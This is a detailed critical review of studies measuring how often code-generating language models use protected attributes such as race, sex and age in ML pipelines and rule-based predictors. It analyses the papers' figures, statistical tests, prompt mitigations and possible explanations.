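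| Average of the other five | three code, two general | about 93% |

CodeGemma had the highest rate, 98.6%, and Gemma 3 27B the lowest. The last row follows from the overall average. Models specialised for code used protected attributes more often than general models. Since no model exceeded 98.6%, the average must be at least 91% for the code models and at most 86% for the general ones. This doesn't show that training on code caused the difference, because the models also differ in size, age and developer.

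The 88.3% average weights all ten models equally. Four of them come from Alibaba and two from Google, and the only closed commercial model, GPT-5 Mini, had one of the lower rates. The average therefore doesn't represent the code that a typical programmer would receive.

None of the 180 pipelines that the researchers checked by hand used a fairness technique, so the high rates did not come from attempts to make the predictors fairer.

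### Race, sex and age separately

The paper shows the rate for each attribute in a bar chart but gives only one as a number: Qwen2.5 Coder 32B used race in 94% of its income pipelines. The overall average at least sets a lower limit for the rest.

An inclusion rate of 88.3% means that the models omitted a protected attribute in about 1,170 of the 10,000 cases. Race accounts for 2,500 cases, since it occurs in five datasets with 50 requests each, and ten models answered them. Suppose that all 1,170 omissions concerned race. The models would still have used it in 1,330 of 2,500 cases, or 53%. The same calculation for other attributes gives:

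| Protected attribute | Cases | Lowest possible inclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 2,500 | 53% |
| Sex | 3,000 | 61% |
| Age | 3,000 | 61% |
| Race, sex and foreign birth combined | 6,000 | 80% |

These are minimums, and the true rates are probably higher, because the omissions are unlikely to have all fallen on one attribute. The last row matters most because many people would object less to a predictor that uses age, city or region than to one that uses race or sex. It shows that the high average cannot be due mainly to age, city and region. Even if the models had used these three every time, they would still have used the others in 80% of cases.

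Gemma 3 27B's average inclusion rate of 71.2% is compatible with frequent use of race and with almost none, because a model that never used race but always used every other protected attribute would average 75%. CodeGemma, by contrast, must have used every protected attribute often in every dataset. It omitted one only about 14 times in 1,000, so even if all 14 omissions fell on the same attribute in the same dataset, it would have used that attribute in 36 of 50 programs, or 72%.

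### Three versions of the main result

Bui and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the average:

| Place in the paper | Pipelines | If-statement task | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 87.7% | 59.2% | 28.5 |
| Introduction and main results | 88.3% | 58.7% | 29.6 |
| One sentence comparing the two tasks | 83.3% | 58.7% | 24.6 |

The figures that the paper prints next to the bars for each of the ten models support the second row. They average about 88.2% for pipelines and 58.7% for the if-statement task. The 83.3% is probably a typo for 88.3%. The same sentence calls the difference of 24.6 a "relative increase", but it is in percentage points. The relative increase from 58.7% to 88.3% is about 50%.

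The abstract's figures are harder to explain. The paper gives the number of models as nine in some places and ten in others, and the number of combinations of model, dataset and attribute as 180 in one place and 200 in another. This suggests that GPT-5 Mini was added late, but the average without it would be about 89.2%, not 87.7%. The researchers may instead have averaged the attributes within each dataset and then averaged the seven datasets. That would give more weight to the crime dataset, which has two protected attributes rather than three.

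None of the paper's conclusions depend on whether the figure is 87.7% or 88.3%. Using 83.3%, which is probably wrong, would shrink the gap between the tasks by about five points.

### A significance test that almost any use would pass

Bui and colleagues also report that 196 of the 200 combinations (98%) differ significantly from a "zero-bias baseline". This is weak additional evidence because the test is very easy to pass.

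A significance test measures how surprising a result would be if some baseline assumption were true. Here, the assumption is that the model includes the attribute in 0.0001% of its programs, or one in a million. The researchers used this tiny number in place of zero because the formula doesn't work with zero. Suppose that a model uses race in just one of 50 programs, a rate of 2%. The test statistic *z* is the distance between this rate and the baseline, divided by the standard error:

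*z* = (0.02 − 0.000001) / √(0.000001 × 0.999999 / 50) ≈ 0.02 / 0.000141 ≈ 141

The researchers used a threshold of *p* < 0.001 with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests to allow for chance findings. With 200 tests, *z* would have to exceed about 4.4 for a result to be significant. A single use of race in 50 programs gives a *z* more than 30 times that.

The formula is also unsuitable for such a rare event. Its approximation works only if the baseline predicts at least a handful of cases, and here the baseline predicts 0.00005 cases in 50 programs. An exact calculation puts the probability of one or more uses at about 0.00005, ten times the corrected threshold of 0.000005. A single use would therefore fail the test, but two would pass easily.

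Either way, a model that uses an attribute in 4% of its programs counts the same as one that uses it in all of them. The 98% therefore shows only that almost every model used almost every protected attribute at least once or twice. The inclusion rate measures how often they did so.

A more informative baseline would be the rate at which the same model keeps nonsense columns, which was 11.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. With that baseline and the same corrected threshold, a protected attribute would have to appear in at least 18 of 50 programs to pass, by an exact calculation. Llama used protected attributes 89.1% of the time, so most of its combinations would probably still pass.

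Both versions of the test treat the 50 programs as independent, but the programs were written in response to 50 wordings of one request about the same list of columns, so a model that keeps age in the first insurance pipeline is likely to keep it in the others. The number of programs makes the rates for these seven datasets fairly precise, but how well those rates apply to other data depends on how typical the datasets are.

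### What the nonsense columns show

The models mostly left out the nonsense columns. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89.1% of the available protected attributes but only 11.0% of the nonsense columns. Bui and colleagues conclude that using protected attributes is "a deliberate choice rather than an inability to filter information".

The second half of this conclusion is well supported. A model that copied every column into the feature list would have kept the favorite colors too. The first half goes further than the evidence, as a comparison of four ways to choose columns shows:

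| How the columns might be chosen | Nonsense columns | Ordinary predictive columns | Protected predictive columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | keep | keep | keep |
| Keep whatever seems to help prediction | drop | keep | keep |
| Favour protected attributes | drop | keep some | keep |
| Keep what helps, unless it is protected | drop | keep | drop |

The results rule out the first and last rows as descriptions of what the models usually did, but don't distinguish between the second and third. A method that optimizes only for accuracy, with no information about which columns are protected, would drop favorite color and keep age when predicting insurance charges, because older people tend to have higher medical costs.

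The published comparison covers only protected and nonsense columns, so it doesn't show how often the models kept ordinary ones. If Llama also kept 89% of ordinary columns, its choices would show no special treatment of protected attributes. If it kept 98%, it would be avoiding protected attributes slightly, and if it kept only 60%, it would be favouring them.

One program in the paper fits the second row well. It comes from a later run in which the researchers prompted Llama not to use protected attributes and to think step by step. The crime dataset has 15 columns, three of them nonsense, and Llama's feature list contained the other 12, including race and foreign birth. According to its published explanation, Llama left out the favorite color and prime number because they might not be relevant to the prediction. The explanation doesn't mention protected attributes. The researchers chose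 this single example to illustrate a failure, so it can't show how often models select columns in this way.

The prompt's wording further weakens the control. Its rule to use only "useful attributes" is effectively an instruction to drop columns such as favorite color, so models that drop them are partly just following instructions. The rule also encourages models to keep race, sex or age wherever these seem likely to improve the prediction. A person might take "useful" to exclude columns the company couldn't lawfully use, but nothing in the prompt suggests this reading.

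Bui and colleagues report no run without the rule, so its effect on the 88.3% is unknown. The prompt for the if-statement task also included the rule, but the rate there was much lower, so the rule can't be the only cause of the high rate for pipelines. Other work also provides some evidence that asking models to be selective doesn't lead them to use every protected attribute. When Chen and colleagues told models to choose only the attributes they thought essential, few of the resulting functions depended on race, though many depended on age and sex.

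Another rule required the models to output only code, without a description, which could have hidden signs of caution. A language model that would normally warn about using race in a credit model could do so only in a code comment. In ordinary use, such a warning might lead the programmer to delete the column. The experiment can't show how often this would happen.

Bui and colleagues accept that protected attributes have legitimate uses, such as auditing a predictor, but hold that these uses need an explicit justification. In high-risk fields, they don't think maximising accuracy justifies including protected attributes along with every other available one. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a model favours protected attributes or ignores the fact that they are protected, since the resulting pipeline is the same.

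This is a good reason to take the inclusion rate seriously, but it doesn't support the word "deliberate". Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that language models "have not learned this lesson" about excluding protected attributes, which seems closer to the second row of the table than the third. Their other evidence is a separate test in which the models, when asked directly, could often tell whether a program used protected attributes. The models therefore probably had the concept, but a model may answer such a question correctly and still not consider which attributes are protected when its task is to write a working predictor.

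If models keep protected attributes only because they look predictive, a short instruction naming the columns to avoid might be enough to stop this. A real preference for those attributes would probably be harder to correct.

### Familiar datasets and added columns

The seven datasets are not a random sample of the tables that companies use. Huang and colleagues chose their three tasks for being the most widely studied in fairness research, and Bui and colleagues chose the other datasets partly for their popularity. The German credit data, for instance, have been public since 1994. The models' training text almost certainly contained many student exercises and tutorials that train a predictor on nearly every column of these tables. A model might repeat this pattern for a famous dataset but be more careful with a bank's own data. It might instead be less careful with the bank's data, since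 the training text must also contain tutorials that use the famous datasets to teach fairness.

The credit task partially tests whether the models were repeating programs they remembered, because Bui and colleagues added columns for race and sex to increase the number of protected attributes. The original data have no column for race and none for sex alone, so a model that simply reproduced a remembered program for this dataset would not include race. CodeGemma must have used race in at least 72% of its credit pipelines, by the calculation above, so memory of existing programs can't fully explain its choices. The other models' averages are too low to support the same argument.

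The added columns also make the task more artificial. A lender that doesn't record race has no race column for a language model to select. The inclusion rate therefore measures how often models select a protected attribute when it is available, not how often deployed predictors use one. The AI Act may make columns for protected attributes more common.

The added columns have little effect on the average. They account for two of the 20 pairs, and if the models had used both in every program, the average for the other 18 would still be 87.0%.

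### Code that nobody ran

Bui and colleagues did not check whether the programs worked, so a pipeline with race in its feature list can count against the model even if it crashes. The if-statement experiment of Sun and colleagues had the opposite problem, because a broken or missing function could count as fair. Bui and colleagues' limit of 512 tokens may also have cut some programs short, which could have changed the result if a program loaded all the columns first and would have removed race later.

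The researchers reply that protected attributes in a program's logic are a fairness problem even when the code has errors. This is reasonable if a programmer would fix the error and keep the feature list, which seems likely for small mistakes such as a missing import. It is less convincing when the program is incomplete. The paper doesn't report how many programs ended at the token limit.

Bui and colleagues call their study mainly empirical and leave for future work the question of why the models chose as they did, along with tests of models that reason at length before answering. They warn that the bias levels they measured are specific to their models, prompts, datasets and metrics, and that nobody should apply them to other settings without checking them there.

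## What raised and lowered the rate in the pipeline experiment

Bui and colleagues repeated their experiment with different kinds of code, numbers of columns, models and fairness instructions. The inclusion rate for pipelines stayed high under most of these changes, but an instruction that named the forbidden columns cut Llama 3.3 70B's rate from 89.1% to 4.2%.

### Rules compared with pipelines

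For the if-statement task, the researchers replaced the request for a particular type of predictor with an instruction to "use conditional statements". The average inclusion rate was 58.7%, compared with 88.3% for pipelines. The published chart gives these averages for each model:

| Model | Type | Rules | Pipelines | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | code | 74.4% | 98.6% | 24.2 |
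| DeepSeek Coder 33B | code | 72.7% | 96.7% | 24.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | general | 64.4% | 94.3% | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | code | 41.3% | 92.8% | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | code | 73.0% | 91.9% | 18.9 |
| Phi-4 | general | 51.1% | 89.3% | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general | 53.7% | 89.1% | 35.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | general | 49.9% | 79.3% | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | general | 43.0% | 78.7% | 35.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | general | 63.6% | 71.2% | 7.6 |

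All ten models used protected attributes more often in pipelines than in rules, but a model's rate in rules poorly predicted its rate in pipelines. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B had the lowest rate in rules and the fourth highest in pipelines. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest rate in pipelines, though its rate in rules was among the five highest.

The paper's clearest example is race in the income task. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B used it in 94% of its pipelines (47 of 50) but showed no statistically significant use of it in rules. Bui and colleagues found 46 combinations of model, dataset and attribute without significant use, and 42 of these occurred only in rules. Some of these models may still have used the attribute, because the paper describes a one-sample t-test with a threshold of *p* < 0.001, and a model could use race in eight of 50 programs (16%) without passing it. Even so, the difference between 16% and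 94% would be very large.

The researchers call such results false negatives. The term is fair if someone uses a test of rules to predict how a model will write pipelines, but the results may accurately describe the rules themselves.

Pipelines had the higher rate in 178 combinations, and the difference was significant at *p* < 0.05 in 165 of them. The paper gives the total number of combinations as 180 in one place and 200 in another, so either two or 22 showed no increase.

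### More columns to choose from

The main experiment used only a few of the crime dataset's 95 ordinary columns. Bui and colleagues also gave nine models (all but GPT-5 Mini) between 5 and 90 of these columns, in steps of five, and raised the limit on each answer from 512 to 2,048 tokens.

In rules, protected attributes became less common as the number of ordinary columns grew. Llama 3.3 70B used them 90% of the time with five ordinary columns and 20% of the time with 90. In pipelines, its rate fell only from 95% to 93%. The researchers report the same pattern for all nine models.

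This could happen without Llama becoming any more careful about race. Each column in a rule needs at least a line of code, and the model has to make up a cut-off and a number of points. Adding a column to a feature list takes only one word. If Llama treated race and foreign birth exactly like the 90 ordinary columns, it would reach a rate of 20% by writing rules for about 18 of the 92. With five ordinary columns, it would reach 90% by using about six of the seven. The paper doesn't report how many ordinary columns the rules used, so we can't check whether this happened.

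The same effect may explain part of the difference in the main experiment, where the models had up to 11 ordinary columns and little space for code. If rules contain fewer columns of every kind, they will also contain fewer protected ones. Whatever the cause, a test of rules on a table with dozens of columns could find little use of race even if the same model's pipelines used it almost every time.

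### Shorter and longer pipelines

Pipelines are also longer than simple rules, so the researchers tested whether difficulty explained the higher rate. In an easy version, the model wrote only the part that loads the data and selects columns. In a complex version, it also had to standardise the data, tune the predictor's settings, guard against overfitting (fitting the training data so closely that predictions on new data get worse) and report five measures of performance. All of these requests included a general ban on protected attributes, because without it the rates were all so high that differences would not show.

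Averaged over nine models, the inclusion rate was 63.3% for the easy version of the pipeline task, 66.5% for the standard one and 70.0% for the complex one. With the same ban, the rate for rules was 47.3%. Because the rate for even the easy version was 16 points higher than that for rules, Bui and colleagues conclude that the task of building a pipeline causes the increase, not its difficulty.

This holds for most of the models. In seven of the nine, the rate was at least 12 points higher in the easy version than in rules. Llama's rates were nearly equal, at 44.9% in the easy version and 42.1% in rules. CodeGemma used protected attributes less often in the easy version (64.3%) than in rules (71.9%), but its rate rose to 94.9% in the complex version. For these two models, much of the increase appeared only when they had to write the rest of the pipeline. Three others, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5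 72B and Qwen3 Coder 30B, had lower rates in the complex version than in the easy one.

The easy version is also harder to score, because the extraction tool listed the features that influence the prediction, and a program that only loads data makes no prediction.

### Type of model, size and temperature

The four models specialised for code had an average inclusion rate of 95.0% in pipelines, compared with 83.7% for the six general models. In rules, the averages were 65.4% and 54.3%, so the gap was about 11 points in both tasks.

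Training on code may not be the reason. The most closely matched models in the experiment are Qwen3 30B and Qwen3 Coder 30B, which share a developer, generation and size. The general model had a slightly higher rate than the code model in pipelines (94.3% against 91.9%) but a lower rate in rules (64.4% against 73.0%).

The researchers tested six versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, to see how size affected the rate. The smallest had the highest rate in both tasks, but the 14-billion version, not the largest, had the lowest. Pipelines had a higher rate than rules at every size. Liu and colleagues had concluded that larger models were more biased from their test with judgmental function names, but these results don't support extending that conclusion to pipelines.

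The researchers also varied the temperature for three models. The main experiment corresponds to a temperature of 0. Each cell gives the rate for pipelines, then for rules:

| Model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 98.6 / 74.4 | 97.2 / 73.4 | 95.6 / 71.5 | 94.5 / 68.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.1 / 53.7 | 88.5 / 55.6 | 87.6 / 53.0 | 83.8 / 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.2 / 63.6 | 83.1 / 62.9 | 82.9 / 60.8 | 67.6 / 62.0 |

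(The paper prints the higher figures under the heading for rules. Its figures for temperature 0 match the main results only if the two headings are switched, as they are here.)

Pipelines had the higher rate in every cell, although the difference was only 5.6 points for Gemma at a temperature of 1.0. Gemma had the lowest pipeline rate of the three models at every temperature. Its rate rose by about 12 points between temperatures of 0 and 0.3, then fell at 1.0.

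### Four instructions about fairness

Bui and colleagues next tried four additions to the prompt. The first was a general request "to avoid producing biased code". The second was a ban that "explicitly prohibits the use of sensitive attributes", the paper's term for protected attributes. The other two combined each of these with an instruction to "think step by step". The paper describes the request and the ban but doesn't print their full wording.

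The inclusion rates in pipelines, in per cent, were:

| Model | Neutral prompt | General request | General request + reasoning | Ban | Ban + reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 96.7 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 98.1 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 98.6 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 91.9 | 93.1 | 93.5 | 79.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 94.3 | 97.9 | 87.6 | 70.9 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.1 | 85.7 | 67.4 | 57.1 | 45.6 |
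| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 92.8 | 92.7 | 73.8 | 51.3 | 45.5 |
| Phi-4 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 75.4 | 56.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.2 | 82.9 | 70.4 | 58.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.7 | 74.3 | 69.3 | 38.1 | 40.4 |
| Average, pipelines | 89.2 | 90.3 | 81.6 | 66.5 | 58.1 |
| Average, rules | 59.7 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The general request did not lower the rate on average, and Gemma's rate rose by almost 12 points. The ban removed about a quarter of the uses of protected attributes, and about a third when combined with reasoning. The paper's statement that explicit instructions to generate unbiased code "prove ineffective" is true only of the general request.

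The averages also combine models that responded very differently to instructions. DeepSeek Coder and CodeGemma hardly responded to any, while the other seven models fell from an average of 86.8% with the neutral prompt to 46.9% with the ban and reasoning. Responses also varied among newer models in *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India. A fairness instruction usually reduced demographic bias, but it made almost no difference to DeepSeek V3.2 and increased the bias of GLM 5.1.

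Some of the measured benefit of reasoning may not be real. Unless the researchers raised the limit for these runs, the reasoning had to share 512 tokens with the code, and a program cut off before its feature list could have counted as free of protected attributes. The base prompt also told the models to output only code, which conflicts with an instruction to reason first. The explanation published with one of Llama's programs begins "This code defines a function", which reads like a description of finished code. If Llama wrote the explanation after the program, the explanation couldn't have influenced the choice of columns.

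With the ban and reasoning, six of the nine models had rates between 40% and 47%, possibly because they dropped race and sex but kept age. Eight of the 20 pairs of dataset and protected attribute concern age, city or region, so a model that always kept these three and always dropped race, sex and foreign birth would have a rate of 40%. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in rules. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to avoid bias, its flip rate for gender fell from 33.53% to 1.80%, but its rate for age fell only from 51.80% to 20.96%, although the instruction named both.

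This is a guess, because Bui and colleagues' paper doesn't give separate rates for race, sex and age under the instructions. It also can't be true of every program, since the published example from Llama, written under the ban with reasoning, used race and foreign birth.

### Naming the forbidden columns

In an appendix, the researchers report testing a fifth instruction on four models. They told the models to "avoid generating biased code by not using any of the following sensitive attributes" and listed race, sex, age, foreign, foreigners, city and region. They used the same list for all seven datasets.

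| Model | Neutral prompt | Ban in general terms | Ban + reasoning | Named columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.7% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.1% | 57.1% | 45.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.2% | 58.6% | 41.3% | 9.3% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 98.6% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 76.2% |

(For CodeGemma with the neutral prompt, the appendix gives 98.8%, not 98.6%.)

For the three larger models, the list almost eliminated the use of protected attributes. A model given the list only has to match names, whereas a general ban requires it to classify columns such as city as protected or not. CodeGemma, by far the smallest of the four, still used protected attributes about three quarters of the time. Bui and colleagues suggest that small models are less able to follow such instructions. But DeepSeek Coder, which has 33 billion parameters and almost never followed the other instructions,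 was not in this test, so we don't know whether size is the deciding factor.

These results contradict part of the paper's abstract, which describes its findings as "robust across prompt mitigation strategies". The difference between pipelines and rules did persist under the first four instructions, where pipelines had the higher rate in all 36 comparisons. But the high rate in pipelines fell by about a third on average with the ban and reasoning, and nearly vanished in three models with the list.

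For Llama, the list must also have shrunk the difference between the two tasks. The researchers didn't test the list on rules, but a rate can't be lower than zero, so pipelines can exceed rules by at most 4.2 points, compared with 35.4 points under the neutral prompt. For Gemma, the limit is 9.3 points, so the original difference of 7.6 points may not have shrunk.

The researchers left the list out of their main comparison because they wanted instructions that work for any task and don't require the user to know about the problem. A user who can name the forbidden columns could delete them from the table before asking for code. The main results therefore describe what happens when a user has never thought about the problem and neither names the columns nor deletes them. The larger models could leave the columns out when told exactly which ones to avoid, and the researchers propose automatic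 checks that would warn users to give such an instruction.

### Whether the models could recognise protected attributes

The rate could be high because models fail to detect protected attributes in a feature list. The word "sex" is easier to miss among ten column names than in a rule such as "if sex is female, subtract five points".

Bui and colleagues had the models classify 560 programs by whether they used a protected attribute in their decision logic. Half the programs were rules and half were pipelines. In each half, 140 programs used at least two protected attributes and 140 used none. One version of the prompt gave only the instruction to classify, another added a definition of protected attributes, and a third also gave race, age and sex as examples.

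The models recognised protected attributes about equally well in rules and in pipelines, with accuracy differing by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. A failure to recognise these attributes therefore can't explain why the models used them 30 percentage points more often in pipelines.

The test was easy, however. To get programs without protected attributes, the researchers removed those columns from the request, so the words "race" and "sex" were unlikely to appear in the code. A model could score well by looking for these words, without working out what the code did with the columns. Every positive example had to use at least two protected attributes, which made this even easier. The published charts also show separate results for only seven models, and DeepSeek Coder, which followed almost none of the instructions, is not among them.

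The results seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo missed most of the age bias in its own functions. It recognised gender bias (39.47%) and race bias (50.00%) more often, but still missed at least half of each. But Huang and colleagues asked whether the code was biased, which requires a judgment about what counts as bias, while models in the newer test had to say whether the code used a certain kind of attribute. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also much older than most of the models in the newer test.

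Research on secure code has found a similar gap between recognising a problem and avoiding it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs with formally proven security flaws and identified the flaw in 78.7% of them. Telling models to write secure code reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, describes this "knowledge–actuation gap" as the central pitfall in the field.

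### Why the models keep these columns

Bui and colleagues' data don't establish the cause, but they make some explanations more plausible than others.

Models may still fail to recognize protected attributes while writing a predictor. The detection test shows only that they could find these attributes when asked, and that this ability didn't differ between the two kinds of code. A general ban left Llama's rate at 57.1%, while the list of names cut it to 4.2%. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working out which columns are protected attributes, at least when the model's main task is something else.

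Another possibility is that safety training, which teaches models to refuse or avoid harmful output, reacts to visible discrimination but not to a feature list. Bui and colleagues write that existing safety mechanisms can more easily reduce overt discrimination, which is consistent with this. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a related effect in Llama 3 70B. When they asked the model directly whether it linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons, the share of biased answers fell from 49.6% without safety training to 8.13% with it. In an indirect word-association test, the share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

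The researchers explain the second result by suggesting that the trained model interpreted "black" as a color, so its safeguards weren't activated. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", which made race clear, the share of biased answers dropped to 38.5%. A column called "race" isn't ambiguous, so the same mechanism probably doesn't explain the feature lists.

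The experiment with different numbers of columns is also evidence against this explanation. With five ordinary columns, Llama used protected attributes in rules 90% of the time. If its safety training strongly discouraged visible rules about race, the rate should have been low even then. However, the crime dataset is about communities, and rules about communities may trigger less caution than rules about individuals. A better test would compare models before and after safety training on both tasks, but Bui and colleagues used only models already trained to follow instructions.

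A third explanation is that the models keep whatever seems likely to make the predictor more accurate. This fits most of the results. In a pipeline, adding a plausible column takes one word, and training determines its weight. In a rule, the model has to choose the weight itself and write several words for it, so it makes sense to use only the most important columns. This would explain why more ordinary columns reduced the use of protected attributes in rules but not in pipelines, and why the models dropped favorite colors. The prompt's request for "useful attributes" would have encouraged it. It also explains why a list of forbidden names worked so well in the larger models, since they would have included those columns only for accuracy.

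The models might also be copying tutorials that treat race and sex as ordinary inputs. Inria's *Encoding of categorical variables*, a lesson from a course on scikit-learn, a popular Python library for building predictors, uses the income dataset. It trains a logistic regression to predict income from every text column, including race, sex and native country. The lesson warns that careless numbering of categories can mislead a predictor, but it doesn't mention fairness. The dataset's official page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996), lists age, race and sex under the role "Feature", and its sample code loads all the features as inputs.

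Language models have seen this dataset. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised its first rows, which often appear in published notebooks, but found no sign that they had memorised other rows. Open-weight models had also memorised parts of the most popular datasets.

Models can copy bad practice that they would recognise as bad. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents that added code to existing projects. All of them reproduced security flaws from the surrounding code, and they often recognised the flaws when they reviewed the result. In 76.5% of cases they attributed their choice to following the existing code, though these self-reports may not describe the real cause. The agents were also copying flawed code from the project they were working on, rather than from their training data.

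Bui and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the models kept race and sex out of habit or out of a preference for accuracy. Under either explanation, a model would drop favorite colors, keep race and sex, and obey a clear list of exceptions. The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle, because tutorials usually include these columns to get accurate predictions. One test would be to tell the models that a protected column had no predictive value in a given table. A model choosing for accuracy should then drop the column, while a model following a habit would tend to keep it.

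## GPT-4o and Gemini choosing attributes under four prompt wordings

Chen and colleagues at the University of Glasgow asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to write decision rules, and varied how freely the models could choose which columns to use. When GPT-4o could choose freely, its rules for predicting income relied heavily on age, sex and marital status and hardly on race. When the prompt named an attribute as protected, the measured bias for that attribute fell to zero.

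The researchers used three datasets that also appear in the pipeline experiment. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant columns, the German credit data had 1,000 people and nine columns, the income data had 26,904 people and 12 columns, and COMPAS had 2,539 people and eight columns. For each dataset and wording, the model wrote 100 functions that each had to return a yes-or-no answer, so a flip rate of 0.62 means 62 of the 100 functions failed the test.

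### How one function passes or fails

A function fails the flip test here if changing only the protected attribute changes its output for more than 10% of people. For age, the researchers sorted people into bands, such as six career stages in the income data, and reassigned each person to every other band in turn.

Suppose a credit function gives an applicant one point each for having a skilled job, owning a home, having good savings and requesting a short loan. It also adds a point for being male. The table shows the results for 1,000 imaginary applicants if the function requires at least three points for approval, and if it requires all five.

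| Points before sex | Applicants | Cut-off of 3: as a man / as a woman | Cut-off of 5: as a man / as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 320 | no / no | no / no |
| 2 | 380 | yes / no | no / no |
| 3 | 230 | yes / yes | no / no |
| 4 | 70 | yes / yes | yes / no |
| Answers that change | | 380 (38%) | 70 (7%) |
| Result | | biased | not biased |

With the higher cut-off, no woman can get a loan, but the function passes because few people come close to approval. It would fail the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' acceptance rates, by the widest possible margin. It would also fail with a threshold of 5%, while both versions would pass with one of 40%. The researchers give no flip rates for other thresholds, so we can't tell how many functions fell just below the one they used.

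The test also doesn't measure how well a function predicts, so one that approved every applicant would count as unbiased. Chen and colleagues leave studying fairness and usefulness together for later work.

### From using everything to naming the attribute

The first wording listed the columns and included the instruction "You need to use all attributes as inputs". The second included the instruction to "just choose some of the attributes you think are essential". The third started with a question about what the model thought it needed for the task, followed by the list and a free choice of attributes. The fourth was the same, except that it started with a definition of protected attributes and an instruction to consider a particular one, such as sex, as protected.

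For sex in the credit task, GPT-4o's flip rate fell from 0.62 under the first wording to 0.21, 0.01 and 0.00 under the other three. The first figure is weak evidence of the model's own preferences, because the prompt required it to use sex. The paper nevertheless presents that figure as GPT-4o's behavior when it isn't told that it may leave columns out.

The researchers also ran the test on the other credit columns, including ordinary ones:

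| Credit column | Use all | Choose the essential ones | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.85 | 0.94 | +0.09 |
| Credit amount | 0.86 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Duration | 0.77 | 0.90 | +0.13 |
| Purpose | 0.85 | 0.73 | −0.12 |
| Checking account | 0.87 | 0.38 | −0.49 |
| Savings | 0.85 | 0.26 | −0.59 |
| Sex | 0.62 | 0.21 | −0.41 |
| Job | 0.90 | 0.15 | −0.75 |
| Housing | 0.83 | 0.03 | −0.80 |

When GPT-4o could choose attributes freely, it was selective, but age affected its decisions most often, ahead of loan size and far ahead of the applicant's savings. Chen and colleagues count only sex as protected in this task, so their bias results leave out the figure for age. Their classification does not settle whether a lender may lawfully use age.

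They tried the first wording only on credit. The results for the other three, with Gemini's for the second, were:

| Task and attribute | GPT-4o: choose the essential ones | Gemini: choose the essential ones | GPT-4o: say what you need first | GPT-4o: attribute named as protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: sex | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Income: age | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Income: marital status | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
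| Income: sex | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Income: race | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Income: region | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS: age | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS: sex | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS: race | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Gemini, whose version the paper doesn't specify, behaved much like GPT-4o. Most differences between them are small enough to be chance with 100 functions each. The clearest exception is race in COMPAS, where Gemini's rate was almost three times GPT-4o's. The paper says age and sex biased "all generated functions" for COMPAS in both models, but the rates it reports range from 0.69 to 0.82.

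The zeros in the last column resemble the pipeline results, where naming the forbidden columns brought three of four models below 10%. Chen and colleagues infer that GPT-4o tends to avoid a protected attribute entirely once the prompt names it. That is likely, but the flip test can't distinguish avoiding an attribute from giving it too little weight to change many decisions. The published template names one attribute at a time, so we also can't tell whether a model warned about sex would still use age.

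The researchers conclude from these four wordings that prompts alone have limited value. Their data suggest otherwise, since the fourth wording is only a prompt and did better than every other method in the paper. However, the user has to know which attributes to name, as with the list of forbidden columns in pipelines.

### Race compared with sex, age and marital status

Race affected far fewer decisions than age or sex when either model could choose attributes freely. Even with a flip rate of 0.00, there could be many functions in which race changed the answer for up to 10% of people. Another measure in the paper makes this unlikely for GPT-4o's income functions.

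Under this measure, the average change ratio, a person scores 1 if no change to the attribute alters the answer. If some change does, and the attribute consists of unordered categories, the score is 1 divided by the number of categories. In the income data, that is 0.5 for sex (two categories), 0.2 for race (five) and about 0.14 for marital status (seven). The averages were 0.998 for race, 0.997 for region, 0.835 for sex, 0.707 for age and 0.569 for marital status.

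Chen and colleagues use these numbers only to rank the attributes, but we can turn them into shares of people. If changing race altered the answer for a share *p* of people, the average would be 1 − 0.8*p*. The average for race is 0.998, which gives a *p* of about 0.0025, or one person in 400, so race had almost no effect on these functions at any threshold. The same calculation gives 33% for sex and 50% for marital status. For age it gives only a minimum, about 35%, because age bands have an order and a change to a neighbouring band scores lower than a change to a distant one.

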